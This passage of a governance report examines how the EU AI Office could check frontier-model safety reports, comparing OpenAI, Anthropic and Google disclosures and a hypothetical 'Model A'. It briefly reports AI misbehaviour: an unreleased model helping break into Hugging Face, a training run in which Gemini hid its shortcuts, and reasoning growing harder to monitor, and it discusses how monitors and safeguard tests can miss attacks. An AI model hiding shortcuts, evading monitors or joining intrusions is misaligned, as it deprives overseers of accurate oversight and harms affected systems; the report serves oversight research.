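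No public decision yet shows how the Office judges a Model Report. The closest precedent may be the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers and later against several other platforms. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but companies took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission ask questions and publish preliminary findings.

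### Plans for evaluators inside companies

Written requests are limited because officials have to know what to ask for. An evaluator who works inside the company for months may find a problem that nobody outside suspected. The AI Office is therefore exploring embedded evaluation. Its online workshop in January 2027 will draw on written proposals from people who have done such work or published ideas about it.

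The European Commission's call covers evaluators' independence, among other topics. An evaluator who spends a year among a company's staff may start to share their view of the risks, or hope for a job there. The call mentions *cooling-off periods*, during which an evaluator cannot take a job at the company, and regular rotation of individual evaluators. The Commission also asks whether evaluators should have public qualification tiers, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should assign them. Evaluators do much of the relevant work under confidentiality agreements, so a fair grading system would need some way to count work they are not allowed to describe.

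The call does not oblige companies to admit an embedded evaluator. The Commission's existing right to employee-level access applies to the model during an evaluation under Article 92, and does not clearly let an expert sit in on meetings or question staff for a year. If a company refused an embedded evaluator, the Office would have to rely on information requests and its own tests, unless a revised Code or a new law required the company to accept one.

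For Model A, an embedded evaluator could watch the staged attacks and see whether staff knew when to expect them. If they did, the 4% miss rate would understate the true rate, and the report and the records might not show the problem.

### Criticisms and remedies

#### Evaluations that nobody can compare

GovAI finds that methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk differ so much that officials struggle to compare providers. One company might report that students with its model planned 30% more steps of a laboratory procedure than students with a search engine. Another might report that its model scored 65% on a virology exam. Both results could be sound, but an official could not tell from them which model is more dangerous. GovAI also finds that officials know little about how providers monitor and escalate worrying biological findings.

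GovAI makes nine recommendations. Its five priorities are to:

- evaluate versions that only trusted customers can use;
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk after release;
- report how well safeguards withstand biological misuse;
- link each capability threshold to a named response;
- report how much a model helps people in a standard format.

The last two would make the fourth step of the assessor's procedure much easier. If every provider stated its response to each threshold, an official could see at once when two companies with equally capable models had taken very different precautions.

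Testing methods change quickly, and a common format may lead providers to keep running an outdated test because the form has a box for it. This is a good argument against prescribing which tests providers run, but a weaker argument against prescribing how they describe them. A form could include fields for the comparison group, the number of participants, the time they had and the uncertainty of the result, whichever test the provider chose. Some of GovAI's recommendations need new guidance or a revised Code. Until then, the Office could get some of the benefit of a common format by sending all providers the same questions under Article 91 and asking them to answer in the same table.

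#### Choices that look like technical facts

Martino Lena argues that the Office can have full access to the evidence and still miss the value judgements behind a safety claim. In one of her examples, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. Overestimating a model is defensible, but the system card does not present it as a choice. In another, OpenAI released Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better science alone would not settle whether that was good enough.

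Her last example concerns Anthropic, which did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and days later committed to embedded evaluators. Anthropic may have had good reasons for either decision, but outsiders cannot tell what they were.

She wants the next version of the Code to include a public taxonomy that the AI Office owns. It would list the points in a model's life at which developers have to make such choices, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Providers would state what they chose at each point and the principle behind the choice. The Office could then see which companies make similar choices and which are consistent outliers, and ask the outliers why they differ.

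All three examples come from public information, so they do not show how much the Office can learn from confidential reports. But the Anthropic example suggests a possible gap in the Code. A provider must explain why it used no outside evaluator, but if it used one, it need not explain why it turned down another. Adding a line to the taxonomy for "evaluators approached or refused" would close that gap.

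The proposal could also produce boilerplate. If the taxonomy had 80 entries, companies would probably have lawyers write 80 safe answers and repeat them for every model. A list of ten choices that could change the decision to release would be more useful to officials. For Model A, the list would include the limit of 0.1, the €10 million definition of a major attack and the decision to stop testing.

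#### Too few people to check

Christoph considers the AI Office badly under-resourced. The unit that supervises models with systemic risk is small, and few independent evaluators can test the most advanced ones. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

If the AI Office receives 40 reports and updates a year and spends 12 person-weeks reading each, it needs 480 person-weeks, or about eleven full-time staff. Checking whether the results are true probably takes far more work, because the Office needs people who can rerun a hacking test or attack a filter as skilfully as the provider's own team.

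Pour Demain, other organisations and researchers such as Stuart Russell asked EU leaders in an open letter to build that capacity. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, so the EU should be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The signatories also want the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

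The Office can make false claims risky by checking only some of the results. If it picked one result in each report at random and reran it, a provider that had misstated 5 of its 50 results would have a 10% chance of being caught in each report. Over six reports with the same share of false results, the chance of being caught at least once would be 47%. Choosing the results that matter most to the decision would catch serious errors sooner. Checking selectively lets a small team do more, but the team still needs a few people with the right skills, and those people can earn much more at the companies the Office supervises.

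#### Cost and exposure

Providers can object that these checks are expensive and expose their secrets. Each additional request also takes time from the specialists who test and protect the model. The Office can limit the burden by asking for existing records first and explaining which claim each request is meant to check. Under the implementing regulation, a provider can also ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline expires.

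Confidentiality rules partly address the objection about secrets. Experts whom the Commission appoints must keep information confidential and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment. If a formal case leads to preliminary findings, the accused company may see the documents they mention, with business secrets removed. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts get full access to the file, and they may not share its contents with the company.

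These rules do not protect against hackers. If the AI Office held working jailbreaks and lists of missing security measures from every leading company, it would be a very attractive target. For the most sensitive material, officials could inspect records on the provider's own systems and take away only their notes. They would then depend on the provider to preserve the originals, so they should at least keep a *cryptographic hash* of each file, a short code that would reveal any later change.

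## How well published reports meet the standard

Outsiders can read a full Model Report only if the provider chooses to publish it. Otherwise, they have to rely on system cards, the public summaries the Code sometimes requires, and the separate risk reports some developers issue.

### What public documents reveal about confidential ones

A weak test provides equally weak evidence in a published report and a confidential one. If Model A's developer publishes a score based on 20 tasks, the AI Office presumably gets a score based on the same 20 tasks, though it may get other results too. Omissions from published reports are harder to interpret, because a developer may have compared its model with human experts but left the comparison out of its system card, even though the Model Report would have to include it.

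A gap in a system card is usually weak evidence of a gap in the Model Report. The strength of the evidence depends on how often developers publish such results when they have them, and nobody outside the companies knows those rates. Suppose half of all developers make the comparison with human experts. If 80% of those publish it, the chance that a developer whose card lacks the comparison has made it anyway is about 17%. If only 30% publish it, the chance is about 41%.

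*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "auditing" only for outside evaluation and verification based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". By that definition, none of the scoring studies below is an audit. They measure how much companies tell the public, and only indirectly how well companies test their models.

### Scores from 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest recent scoring. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Two areas are directly relevant to Model Reports. "Risk Assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, human uplift trials, outside review, outside testing before release, and bug bounties. "Information Sharing" covers system prompts, behaviour specifications and incident reports, among other things.

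| Company | Signed the Code's safety chapter | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | B- | C |
| Meta | No | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F | D | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | D- | F |

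The signatories include the three top-ranked companies and two of the three that failed, so whether a company signed is a poor guide to how much it publishes. Mistral came last. If it has a systemic-risk model, its Model Report must either contain far more than its public documents or fall far short of the Code.

The experts could not tell which, because the Future of Life Institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their models' parameters, so the Institute could not assess the security half of the mitigations in a Model Report. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every area. The Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, which may influence its choice of indicators, although the outside panel gave the grades. All the late-2026 system cards appeared after the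 cut-off date.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) shows how unreliable numerical scores can be. It compares ten models on seven indicators, including capability, resistance to repeated attacks, privacy and transparency. The models had similar capability scores, but their scores for resistance to repeated attacks ranged from 0.15 to 0.52, where higher is better. The researchers estimated 13 of the 70 values themselves and took the rest from tests that used different methods, so they present the scores as an illustration and do not emphasise the ranking. An official could not use such a table to compare two Model Reports, but it suggests that similarly capable models can differ a lot in safety.

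### Older scores

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' public documents with the third draft of the Code. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published it in July 2025, just as the final Code came out. For each measure under the draft's sixteen safety commitments, it collects passages that describe something similar from the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most measures, it includes relevant passages from at least five companies.

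This is good evidence that the drafters built mostly on what companies already did or had promised to do. It is much weaker evidence of compliance, which Stelling and colleagues expressly did not assess. A company that promises outside testing in its framework is quoted as a match whether or not it does the testing. Five companies out of more than a dozen are also a minority.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* scored individual tests in more detail. It applied the STREAM reporting standard to the public spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the write-up independently, then the whole team of three settled disagreements. The team then sent the results to the companies for comment.

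Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the other seven, which included full details of elicitation, an example question, and concrete conditions that would prove the conclusion wrong. The reporting on any single test met far fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

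Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find the fault in a laboratory procedure. Each could have reported both confidence intervals and human scores, but none did. Only Google gave intervals, and it was the only one that left out human scores.

The o3 report also shows how the choice of test format can hide progress. OpenAI used an easier version of the test, in which each question has only one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires picking out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. An official who saw only the first pair of scores might have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it, but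 OpenAI could have warned readers that scores on the easier version might no longer rise as models improved.

The study covers only three reports, which the researchers chose partly because they were unusually detailed, so the industry average was probably lower. It leaves out red-teaming and human uplift studies. One of the three analysts was the lead author of STREAM, which helps in applying its criteria correctly but makes the analysts less likely to question them.

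Broader measures of openness got worse during 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, the drop may be partly because four companies joined the index for the first time and all scored in the bottom half. But new entrants cannot explain why Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports for the index scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort a company put into being scored.

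Sometimes developers released a model before publishing a report on it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had still not published one a week later, and the version of the report that the STREAM study scored came out on 27 June. California's law has since made such a delay illegal for the models it covers.

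Even when documents exist, readers may struggle to find the same information in each. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face model cards, and counted 947 different section names, about nine for each model. The Code's five blocks should reduce this problem for the AI Office, but they don't help readers of system cards.

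Agents had even less documentation. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a summary of the AI Agent Index, lists only four products in the index with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A card for the underlying model may not cover what the model can do with a browser and a user's passwords. Measure 7.1 requires the provider to describe those affordances to the AI Office.

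### OpenAI's account of its own practices

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) appeared on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. OpenAI does not go through the Code measure by measure in it, but most of the practices it lists have an obvious place in a Model Report:

| Practice that OpenAI lists | Closest measure |
|---|---|
| Model Spec | 7.1 |
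| Preparedness Framework, its rules for identifying and managing serious risks | 7.2 |
| Extensive testing before release, system cards with major releases | 7.3 |
| Red Teaming Network of outside experts, work with American and British government testers | 7.4 |

None of the practices in the post clearly matches Measure 7.5, on wider changes to the risk landscape. The post also gives no test results and no example of a practice that fell short. It does not mention the Hugging Face break-in, although OpenAI had revealed its models' role in the incident ten days earlier. The post therefore helps readers find OpenAI's evidence but provides almost no evidence of compliance itself.

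OpenAI (2026) had announced a more specific document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May. It applies parts of the older Preparedness Framework to the Code and to California's law. It covers all four of the Code's specified risks, as well as model reporting, security, incident response and input from outside experts.

System cards don't cover the same list of risks as Model Reports. In the card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI tracks three categories of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Harmful manipulation is not one of them, but OpenAI still has to assess it for the AI Office, so the Model Report should contain a risk analysis that has no counterpart among the card's tracked capabilities. An outsider who relied on the card instead of the Model Report would get a fair idea of the cyber evidence but could be badly wrong about manipulation.

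### Three developers' documents against Measures 7.1 to 7.5

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cover much of what the Code requires in their most recent documents, but they spread it over several publications. Anthropic issues a system card with each model and a separate Risk Report on the catastrophic risks of its AI systems and the measures against them, including security controls. Google summarises its evaluation results in model cards and publishes what Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page calls "the full results" in safety reports. The title of its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, "Safety & Security Report", is the closest to the Code's own.

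| Measure | OpenAI (GPT-6 and GPT-6.2) | Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and 5.2) | Google (Gemini 4 Argon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Model and behaviour | Public Model Spec; system prompts not public in March 2026 | Public constitution; system prompts public for its own apps | Model card; system prompts not public in March 2026 |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Named capability tiers; leadership can overrule the safety advisers | Risk Report; thresholds largely in words | Safety framework; in June 2026, unclear who could stop a release |
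| 7.3 Tests and mitigations | Long sections on capabilities and safeguards; manipulation not a tracked category | Hacking tests and attacks on safeguards; security controls in the Risk Report | Results in the safety report, summary in the card |
| 7.4 Outside reports | Sections on UK AISI and Apollo Research | METR's findings; no public reason why UK AISI lacked early access to Mythos 5.1 | Promise to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate" |
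| 7.5 Wider changes | Long section on how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning | Higher estimate of alignment risk after incidents | Training run in which the model hid more of its shortcuts |

The comments on who decides come from the Future of Life Institute. Its evidence predates all of these models, so the companies may have changed their procedures since.

#### OpenAI

The space a developer gives a subject is a rough sign of the developer's priorities. OpenAI devotes about 28 pages of the GPT-6 Astra card to monitorability, while the section on its internal use of Astra takes up less than a page. That is very little for a company whose unreleased model had helped break into Hugging Face two months before. The sections named after outside evaluators take up three or four of the 70 pages before the section on dangerous capabilities.

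OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines the threshold for the card's main cyber conclusion. A model is "Critical" if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover vulnerabilities that nobody knew about and devise new attacks that use them against a wide range of well-defended systems, all without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's tests support much of this, especially the attack in which Astra used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. The test on Chrome's V8 is weaker support, because it covers one program and the definition requires many systems. But OpenAI does not need to prove every part of the definition before accepting a conclusion that obliges it to add safeguards.

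Concluding that a model falls below a tier requires stronger evidence than concluding that it reaches the tier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the "High" level for self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol, which shares its system card, did not. An official comparing the two in a Model Report should therefore examine Sol's rating most closely. The provider would have to show each model's results separately and state how far Sol fell below the tier.

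The September update that added a caution about reliability to the GPT-6 Astra card also clarified which tests OpenAI had built after training. It explained how the test in which Astra never attacked a forbidden target related to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident. These details matter because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and still misbehave elsewhere. The public change log is good practice, but an official would have needed these details on the day of release.

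#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) makes clear that the two are again one model with different safeguards, the kind of description Measure 7.1 requires.

The reasons for proceeding are harder to follow. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The evidence supports the direction of the change, and Anthropic deserves credit for counting outside events against its own model. But readers can't judge from the words alone whether the evidence supports "low" rather than "moderate". The expert panel advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

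A reader also needs several documents. The forum post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes the September card as more than 200 pages long and recommends reading the August Risk Report as well. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the November card for Fable 5.2 presented its alignment risk assessment as a change from an earlier one. This avoids repetition, but an error in the earlier assessment carries over unless someone rereads that assessment.

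Mowshowitz objects to another part of that card, accusing Anthropic of "gaslighting" readers about one of its scenarios for autonomous AI. A provider can expect the AI Office to raise similar objections in milder language, and would save time by including the strongest of them in the Model Report with a reply.

#### Google

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the date of the Gemini 4 Argon card as 13 October 2026. The accompanying safety report finds no significant acceleration of AI research, but this finding depends heavily on what counts as significant.

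Suppose AI makes 30% of a research team's work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days then takes 73, so the team works about 1.4 times as fast. If AI instead speeds up 80% of the work tenfold, the project takes 28 days and the team works about 3.6 times as fast. A Model Report should therefore state how large a speed-up the provider would call significant and how much of the work the provider found to be automated.

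Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, on an earlier model, describes how the company used published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement to build scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Google acknowledges that the resulting estimates of harm are "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data", and sensibly uses them to decide which scenarios deserve attention first. But under the Code, the provider also has to compare its estimate with a limit, so it would have to give the range and show that even the pessimistic end is acceptable.

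### Recurrent faults

The same five faults appear in documents from different years and companies. With Model A's figures, they would look like this:

| Fault | Sentence in the report | What the reader needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion without a threshold | "Model A poses a low cyber risk." | The lone-attacker estimate is 0.09 major attacks a year; the limit for all cyber scenarios together is 0.1 |
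| No human baseline | "Model A solved 42 of 100 hacking tasks." | Security professionals solved 18 of a random 30, or 60% |
| Unclear model version | "Model A solved only 6 of 100 hacking tasks." | This was the chat version, which refused 80 of them |
| Safeguards named but not tested | "Filters and monitoring prevent misuse." | 20 of 1,000 attacks got past the safeguards, and staff missed 2 of 50 staged attacks |
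| Selective summary of outside findings | "Outside testing was consistent with our results." | The outside team got a score of 51%, above the 50% tier |

Every sentence in the middle column except the fourth is arguably true, so an official who checks only for false statements would miss most of these faults.

The easiest way to spot a missing threshold is to ask what result would have led to a different conclusion. The STREAM study found no concrete answer in any of its three reports. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, counts a score as a safety claim only if someone uses it to support a conclusion about safety. For five types of claim, it sets out the materials readers need and the typical gaps.

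The Gemini 2.5 Pro report looked more reassuring than it should have because it left out human scores. Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, and the results showed steady improvement. When the STREAM researchers added published scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of those comparisons favors the model, because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Even so, an official who learned that the model was about as good as an expert would ask very different questions from one who learned only that it was better than the last model.

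A company can miss mistakes about model versions in its own checks. Two days after releasing the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections where "Fable" had been mislabeled "Mythos". It also corrected the effort setting at which Fable had done best on one benchmark, from "max" to "high". Neither correction changed a conclusion about risk, as far as the change log shows. In a report on Model A, however, the same labeling mistake would confuse a version that refuses to hack with one that doesn't. A Model Report is due by the day of release, so a provider that later corrects its public card should check whether the report it sent to the AI Office has the same error.

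Companies often name a safeguard, or even a test of it, without giving a result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's promise of "rigorous testing by internal security teams, supplemented by external experts". The assessors gave the company 10% for outside replication of its safeguard tests because it did not describe the process, the methods or the experts' qualifications. The company had also committed to publishing model cards, but only with performance on public benchmarks, so the cards would not show what the safeguard tests found.

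The fifth fault is the hardest for a reader to detect, because the evidence is in a document the reader does not have. In its September card, Anthropic says METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". That summary may be fair, but "consistent" can mean either that the evaluator reached the same conclusion or only that it found nothing to rule the conclusion out. Model A's developer could call an evaluator's score of 51% consistent with its own score of 42%, because the two uncertainty intervals overlap.

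GovAI notes that developers and evaluators may disagree about which findings belong in a summary, which can delay publication or cause relevant context to be left out. Publishing the evaluator's full report avoids this problem. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information and did not require METR to get their approval before publishing. The four companies accepted these terms voluntarily, which weakens the argument that no developer would accept them.

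Developers have reasons to leave things out. Detailed reports can expose secrets and take longer to prepare and review, and a published test question may end up in the next model's training data. The STREAM study accepts the concerns about security and training data but points out that publishing one sample question, with dangerous details blacked out, would do little harm. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers could not tell whether it tested simple recall or the ability to plan.

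If information is too sensitive even for that, *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows a developer to show it to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, which then publicly confirms what it saw. Model A's developer could do this for its monitoring system, keeping the detection rules secret while the institute confirmed that it had read them and watched the 50 staged attacks. Readers would have to trust the institute, but they would no longer depend on the developer's word alone.
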